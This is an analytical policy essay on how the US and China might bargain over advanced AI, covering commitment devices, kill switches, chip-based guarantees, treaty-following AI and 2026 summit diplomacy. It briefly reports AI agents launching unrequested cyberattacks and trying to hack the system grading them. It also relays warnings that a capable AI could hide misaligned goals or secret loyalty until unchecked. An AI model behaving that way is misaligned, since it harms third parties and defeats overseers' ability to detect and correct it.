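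Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't free himself when he later wanted to steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic, however, could change its own commitments. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up to represent the public interest.

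Anthropic's current policy contains a small version of "burn the lead". If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic itself judges that it has a significant lead. The company says it might also pause in other circumstances. With its rivals as close as they were in October, the firm commitment to delay may never apply.

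Keeping a promise can be expensive, as OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows. The company removed its cap on investors' returns, and eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured. The nonprofit did get something substantial in return, a new stake that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. But the cap was meant to benefit humanity in general, and the public had no vote on the exchange.

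A company may also be unable to keep a promise it wants to keep. Early in June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, when the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. On 26 June the government let Mythos return, but only for selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

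The government needed very little legal process. The Harvard Law Review describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence and which the Commerce Department can send without warning or public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that it is far from clear whether remote use of a model counts as an export. This doubt didn't help customers, because Anthropic complied within hours. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the White House had issued an executive order days earlier that explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

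Anthropic objected to how the US government acted, but it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. So even under the law Anthropic wants, whether it could keep its promises to foreign customers would depend on the government.

The episode also suggests that reputation restrains the leader somewhat while it still wants customers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that "it is never a good idea to have one option". An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government did reverse itself in less than three weeks. But Anton Leicht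 of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. A bigger American lead would weaken this restraint further.

Changes of administration make long promises even harder to keep. The next administration scrapped President Biden's rule on exporting chips and model weights after four months. A deal that ran from 2029 to 2040, as in Plan A, would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a one-in-five chance of bringing in a president who abandoned the deal, the deal would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of surviving both. China's leadership will probably change too, since Xi Jinping turns 87 in 2040.

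### Giving something up early

A transfer the leader has already made doesn't depend on the next president. In the earlier example, the rival expects 3 from fighting now and only 1 from waiting, so the leader has to make up the difference of 2 with something it can't take back. How much it has to give depends on who holds the gift.

| Early transfer | Rival's payoff from waiting | Rival's payoff from attacking now |
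|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| 2, held by the rival | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + (0.5 × 8) − 2 = 4 |
| 4, held by the rival | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + (0.5 × 6) − 2 = 5 |
| 2, held by a third party and forfeited if the rival attacks | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |

As before, the leader has to give 4 if the rival can keep the gift and attack anyway. If a third party holds the gift and would return it to the leader after an attack, 2 is enough.

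The United States and Iran used a third party in 1981, when they barely trusted each other. Washington moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the first payments only after confirming that the American hostages had left Iran. Iran fared worse in September 2023, when $6 billion of its oil money moved to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Within weeks, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar that Iran wouldn't be able to use the money.

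A third party can therefore hold the gift safely only while it can resist pressure from the leader. One solution would be to release the gift to the rival in instalments as the lead grew. Early on, when the rival might be tempted to take the gift and attack, the third party would still hold most of it. By the time the leader could bully the third party, the rival would have the gift and would be too weak to gain from a war.

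The form of the transfer also matters. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so China would have good reason to prefer chips, factories or model weights on its own territory to money in a foreign bank. A leader with a decisive advantage could still destroy or seize these, but only by attacking another country, which is a much bigger step than missing a payment. Early transfers are also the most mature of these devices, since governments already know how to hand over money and equipment. Their main drawback is that the leader has to hand over the assets before it knows whether it will win.

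A slower shift in power can also close the gap. If the rival's chance of winning a later war fell to 30% instead of 5%, its threat of war would be worth (0.3 × 9) − 1.8 = 0.9, and the gap would shrink to 1.1. If the chance stayed above about 42%, there would be no gap.

The leader could break a promise to go slowly, but the rival would still be strong when it noticed, so it could respond before the balance of power had shifted far. Each side would rely on a long series of small promises instead of one enormous one. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, trading one step for another, rather than a one-time ceremony. The wartime allies cooperated despite spying on each other throughout, although they also had a common enemy.

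### Ownership that comes with control

Joint ownership could make a promise to share unnecessary, because the rival would already own part of the AI, but holding shares is not enough by itself. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France, and lent a billion dollars towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its contracts, then changed its mind and asked for uranium. France refused, and Iran never received any, although it was still a shareholder. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

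A minority owner would have real control only if the project couldn't work without it. For example, engineers could encrypt a model's weights and split the key, so that the model would start only if American and Chinese officials both entered their parts. This would give China more power than a vote that the United States could ignore. But the country that housed the computers might copy the weights while the model was running, or use what it had learned to train a new model alone. The legal forms for joint ownership are well understood, and splitting a key is standard cryptography, but nobody has shown that the two together could stop the government guarding the computers from taking a frontier model for itself.

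### Chips that enforce limits

AI chips could enforce some limits without a government having to act. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could report what the chip had been used for, or block work that broke agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size.

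Both countries would have to trust the device. People have long suspected the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, of planting weaknesses in two encryption standards, and China could suspect the same of an American chip. The study suggests that rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification. The AI chip would work only if the two processors gave matching outputs, so a hidden flaw in one of them wouldn't be enough to cheat. One casing could be placed inside another for the same reason.

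A cheat could also corrupt the factory, divert finished devices to a secret site, or stockpile ordinary chips. Inspectors could thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. This would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one doctored device if there were 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a country that wants to train a large forbidden model, which takes many chips, than one that wants to steal an existing model, which might take a single compromised device.

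The study mostly assumes that other countries can deter cheating by retaliating once inspectors detect it. That assumption fails once a leader has a decisive advantage, because it could then openly make new chips without the extra processor. Chips with the processor would protect the rival only if they had already stopped the leader from getting that far ahead. They are also some way from ready. Commercial security chips exist, but their makers didn't design them to withstand a hostile government, and both sides would probably need to design a new casing together.

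### Kill switches in the rival's hands

Under Plan A, the United States would put almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. Forethought explains that each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country, and would stop working without them.

The United States couldn't defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the equipment as it left so that China couldn't use it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this makes destruction more likely and a battle over the buildings less likely. Each side would also keep a smaller "cold storage" stock of compute that would survive if the deal collapsed, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. The United States would then regain its tenfold advantage, which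 gives it a reason to agree and China a reason to hesitate before pressing the button.

Forethought sees three ways in which the arrangement could fail. China might notice a violation too late, because a secret intelligence explosion with that much compute might take only days. It might notice in time but be unable to respond quickly enough, because the United States had already disabled the shutdown mechanism or flown in troops. Or it might decide not to act, because it would lose its own data centres too. The United States might also have copied out its best model by then, so China would still be behind. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would have to destroy American chip factories and robots as well, and by the 2030s these could make up most of the economy. Forethought is most worried that China would decide not to act, and notes that future presidents may care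 less about the danger than those who signed.

It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat much more credible, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies, and officials would have no chance to stop it. A third power would also complicate the arrangement. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

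Kill switches are also better at preventing a race than at enforcing a promise to share. China wouldn't carry out such a destructive threat over a cut in its share of AI revenue, just as it wouldn't launch a nuclear strike over one. If each "continue" message covered only a small batch of chips, China might be able to respond more mildly, by switching off a few per cent of American compute over a missed payment. No government has built or tested such a system. A leader that already had a decisive advantage could probably break it, so the system is valuable because it lets the rival act before then.

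### AI systems that keep the agreement

All these devices restrain a leader from outside, but AI systems might also restrain it from inside if they did most of the government's work and wouldn't help it break its word. Today a president who wants to break a treaty needs officers, lawyers and engineers to carry out the plan, and some of them may refuse or tell the press. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that if AI agents were willing to break the law for their owners, a country's promises before AGI about what it will do afterwards would be harder to believe. Its example is an agreement between two leading nations to stop racing and split the economic gains.

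*Treaty-Following AI* explores the opposite possibility, in which states build agents that comply with particular treaties and use them to assure each other that they will keep their commitments. Suppose the American systems that ran payments, data centres and military logistics refused orders that violated the agreement with China. A future president who wanted to stop sharing would have to replace them first, which would take time and be hard to hide. Unlike sanctions or reputation, this restraint could hold even if no other country was strong enough to punish the United States, and it would grow stronger as governments relied more on AI.

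The people who train the next generation of systems could defeat this safeguard by leaving the treaty out of their training. China would therefore need a continuing right to inspect new models and confirm that the ones in use were the ones it had inspected. It would also need to know that a model that obeyed the treaty in tests would keep obeying it. Kokotajlo warns in his interview that a very capable AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer needed to. An AI secretly loyal to one president could hide its loyalty in the same way.

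Parties can also honestly disagree about what a treaty requires. An AI system might misread a clause and block a legitimate defensive operation, and the United States would be reluctant to accept that risk without a way to overrule the system. But if the president alone could overrule it, China would again be relying on the president's word. An override that needed the agreement of Congress, the courts or a joint commission would be safer for China, if American engineers couldn't bypass it. These problems make treaty-following AI the least mature of these devices, and China could insist on the inspections and override rules only while the United States still needed its consent.

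## Bargaining now or bargaining from strength later

The best time for China to insist on inspections is before the United States gets far ahead. The United States may prefer to negotiate later, when it expects to have more bargaining power. Timing affects both the terms of a deal and each side's reasons for wanting one, which change as the race goes on.

### A sure share or a gamble for everything

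*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a bargain in which each country gets a sure share instead of gambling for everything. This bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for not knowing your own place in a society when you choose its rules.

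The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a modest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to put people on the Moon, and neither knew which would get there first. They agreed that no country could claim the Moon as its territory. The treaty has lasted almost 60 years, but both sides gave up something of little practical value.

A simple model shows when such a bargain is possible. Suppose each country values a share of the benefits at the square root of that share. Getting everything is worth 1, and getting a quarter is worth √0.25 = 0.5, so the first quarter matters as much as the other three together. A country that believes it has a 40% chance of winning everything, and otherwise getting nothing, values the race at 0.4. It would accept any guaranteed share of at least 16%, since √0.16 = 0.4. The smallest share a country will accept is therefore the square of its believed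 chance of winning.

Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 40%. These add up to 130%, so they can't both be right. But a deal is still possible, because the United States would accept 81% and China would accept 16%, which leaves 3% to spare. If they instead put their chances at 95% and 50%, they would demand 90% and 25%. Those demands add up to 115%, so no division can satisfy both.

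So uncertainty is enough only if the two governments' combined optimism stays within limits, and it may not. Both governments may feel fairly sure of the result even if an outside observer finds the race hard to call. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders believe time is on their side. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China's efforts to build its own chip industry were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

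### How fear of a catastrophe brings a deal back

Racing may also end in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either side. If both countries think the chance of this is 20%, a 95% chance of winning becomes a 76% chance of winning something worth having, and a 50% chance becomes 40%. Their demands fall to 58% and 16%, and a deal is possible again. In this example, a 7% chance of catastrophe would be just enough to make a deal possible.

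The countries don't have to be equally worried, but it matters which of them is.

| Believed chance of winning (US, China) | Who expects a 20% chance of catastrophe | US demand | China's demand | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 40% | Neither | 81% | 16% | 97% | Yes |
| 95%, 50% | Neither | 90% | 25% | 115% | No |
| 95%, 50% | Both | 58% | 16% | 74% | Yes |
| 95%, 50% | Only China | 90% | 16% | 106% | No |
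| 95%, 50% | Only the United States | 58% | 25% | 83% | Yes |

Fear lowers the more confident country's demand more, because that country was asking for more to begin with. Someone who wants a settlement should therefore probably put more effort into convincing American officials than Chinese ones that the race is dangerous.

The table assumes that a deal removes the danger completely. If a deal only cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the demands would be 71% and 20%, which still add up to less than 100%. A race could also shrink the prize without destroying it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a smaller fraction of the benefits can be worth more if cooperation makes the total much larger. If sabotage and haste destroyed a quarter of the gains, the demands in the second row would fall by a quarter, to 68% and 19%.

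The results depend heavily on the assumption that value rises with the square root of a country's share. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people are usually more risk-averse than this implies, and that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis are based on the same assumption of greater risk aversion. An equally risk-averse country would accept a very small share to avoid a real chance of getting nothing. But governments also want power over each other, and a president might value the last quarter of it as much as the first. If value rose in direct proportion to the share, countries that put their chances of winning at 90% and 40% would demand those shares, which add up to more than 100%, so they could not reach a deal unless they feared catastrophe. The argument is therefore stronger for medicine and money than for military power.

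The winner also has to keep its word, which brings back the commitment problem. When the United States demands 81%, China can get at most 19%. By the same arithmetic, China would need to be about 92% sure of receiving that share to prefer the promise to a 40% chance of winning.

### What a leader hopes to gain by waiting

The usual reason to wait is to gain leverage. In the model, a country whose chance of winning falls from 40% to 20% will settle for 4% instead of 16%. American leverage would grow in this way only if the lead grew too. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, gives some idea of whether it would. It estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American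 cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on chip rental, smuggling and sales.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In three of the four cases, the compute gap is smaller in 2030 than in 2027. If the American government waited until 2030 to bargain, it would have a larger compute lead only if it enforced the controls well and China's chip industry disappointed. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddled middle course on the controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. But automated research might still widen the gap in models, which would also give the United States leverage.

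Waiting can also produce clearer evidence of danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any serious way. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong.

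Better evidence would also make governments more willing to bargain. With beliefs of 95% and 50%, if both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, their demands add up to 104% of the total, so there is still no deal. An accident that convinced both sides to raise that estimate to 20% would produce one. But waiting for such an accident works only if it is serious enough to persuade governments and mild enough for them to recover from.

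Verification might improve as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help countries make agreements that are impossible today, because new forms of monitoring could confirm that each side was complying without exposing its secrets. Marsh expects verification to get harder as the number of chips grows and China makes more of its own. Both may be right, since inspectors could have better tools and a harder job. But the two governments can keep talking while engineers develop those tools, so the prospect of better verification is a weak reason to put off negotiations.

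### What waiting costs

Delay shrinks the share the follower can hope for. The next table assumes that both countries agree on the odds and ignore the risk of catastrophe.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts | Most the follower could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 51% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 19% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

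When both sides are equally likely to win, half of the benefits are left to bargain over after each side has received its minimum. When the leader is 99% sure of winning, only 2% is left. A deal is still possible in theory, but the leader would gain so little from it that a hard vote in Congress could easily stop it. The follower would also get so little that a desperate alternative such as sabotage might look better.

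Fear of a catastrophe would last longer than doubt about who will win. A leader that was certain to win the race, but saw a 20% chance that it would end in disaster, would accept as little as 64% in a deal that removed the danger, leaving up to 36% for the follower. This reason to share would also disappear once the leader had built superintelligence and believed that it was under control. A leader that was years ahead could also lower the risk by slowing down alone, without giving its rival anything.

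In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or control the world's dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union would have no veto over punishments for cheating. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. It abstained when the United Nations commission approved the plan at the end of the year, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind and to trust the United States to disarm later. The monopoly gave the United States less bargaining power than it might have expected, because Stalin had already decided to catch up.

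Governments that wait may also run out of time to negotiate. The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972, and they covered silos and submarines that satellites could count. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would make it much faster to negotiate treaties and create institutions. If AI began to improve itself within months, negotiators who had waited for the lead to grow might still be negotiating definitions when the lead became decisive.

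They also suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, so that leaders would recognise it. Governments could go further and negotiate terms now that would bind them only when AI reached the trigger. Each side would give up little today, and both would choose the terms while still unsure who would win. But the side in the lead would be the first to know that its AI had reached the trigger, and could keep quiet.

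### The calls for pacing

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI development had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The attacks involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did little economic damage. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

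He proposed three steps that needn't happen in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. And democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

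In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown impossible. Eight months later, new evidence of danger had persuaded him to ask for one, which supports the view that such evidence will make agreement easier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Karpf welcomes the idea of slowing down but asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. This matters even more between countries, because Amodei wrote that the United States wouldn't lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown, which reassures American readers but means to Chinese officials that China would stay in second place.

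A limit on the speed of AI development preserves the US lead, while a ceiling on capability slowly removes it. Suppose China is three months behind and both countries agree to halve their speed. China stays equally far behind in capability, and now needs six months to reach the current US level. If they instead agree on a ceiling, the United States has to wait at it while China catches up. Plan A uses a ceiling that the two governments raise together.

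In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined possible American laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still thought a complete halt was neither possible nor desirable. He wanted Washington to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

### Throttling in exchange for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take a position between bargaining now and waiting for a decisive lead. They argued in October that China would not accept a pacing deal that left it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to aim for a mutual deal and to be ready to threaten to slow China's AI development to get one. The obvious way to slow it is to tighten restrictions on chips and rented compute.

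Unlike in Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would use the strength it already has instead of waiting until it had beaten China, and it would ask China to slow down alongside it.

A threat of this kind works only if it is conditional. Suppose an equal pacing deal is worth 50 to China, racing freely is worth 60 and racing while throttled is worth 35. If the United States throttles China even after it signs, the deal is worth only 30. With these invented values, China would race if it were never throttled or if it were throttled either way, and would sign only if it were throttled for refusing but not after signing.

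| American policy | China's value if it signs | China's value if it refuses | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never throttle | 50 | 60 | Refuse |
| Throttle only if China refuses | 50 | 35 | Sign |
| Throttle whatever China does | 30 | 35 | Refuse |

Amodei's combination of coordination and firm export controls risks putting China in the last row. He could reply that the controls protect against cheating, and that a China with fewer chips would gain less from breaking a deal. Rhodium Group describes a related argument, that the United States can safely slow down only if something slows China too. In that argument, throttling China is a substitute for its agreement. Goldstein and Salib would use throttling to get that agreement, so Washington would have to stop when China signed, which would be hard for officials who believed the controls were working.

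Threatening to stop selling H200s would put little pressure on Beijing, which has been holding back purchases of them. Threatening to cut off rented compute would work better. Rhodium Group's figures suggest that strict enforcement could roughly double the compute gap in 2027, so the United States still has something to threaten with. If China's chip production grows quickly, the threat will be much weaker by 2030, so anyone who accepts Goldstein and Salib's approach has good reason to try it soon.

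China can throttle exports too. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the United States had suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China had suspended its new controls. This shows that two such threats can produce a bargain, but this one was only a truce, and neither country accepted a limit on its AI.

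### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, while the American lead in models was only a few months, so the year is an early test of bargaining before anyone has won. At their first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought such talks could teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. The talks could also make a deal easier, since two governments that are both too optimistic about winning might lower their demands if they knew more about each other.

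Officials from both countries also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for three days from 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The governments agreed to create the channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

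They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. In the official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. The difference is unlikely to cause a dispute, but a treaty that limited "superintelligence" would need both governments to mean the same thing by it.

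The summit's announced results did not include a slowdown, a limit on training, inspections or a division of AI's benefits. The heads of leading American laboratories had just asked for a slower pace, but Washington hadn't adopted their proposal. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting companies police themselves. A government that hasn't decided to slow its own companies can't credibly offer to slow them in return for Chinese restraint.

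In November, just before the next meeting, Washington used one of the levers that Goldstein and Salib's approach would need. A new Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips overseas. According to Rhodium Group, it also required licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in South-East Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Washington doesn't seem to have offered to relax the rule if China paced its AI development, though it still could.

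Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relationship as a whole. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

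The two governments' agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions was the most concrete result for AI. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The governments may have agreed so easily because the rule does not require either of them to give up any chance of winning. It therefore requires no compensation and no judgement about who is ahead.

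These meetings are poor evidence that an early settlement is impossible, because neither government has publicly offered the other a share of AI's benefits in return for limits. But uncertainty about who will win hasn't been enough to produce such an offer. Both governments may be too confident of winning, or not worried enough about a catastrophe. Each may also doubt that the other would keep its word. Talks about the evidence could help with the first two problems, but the third requires a way to hold the winner to its promises.

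Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce are already on the agenda. If Washington wanted to try Goldstein and Salib's approach, it could add the new rule on rented chips.
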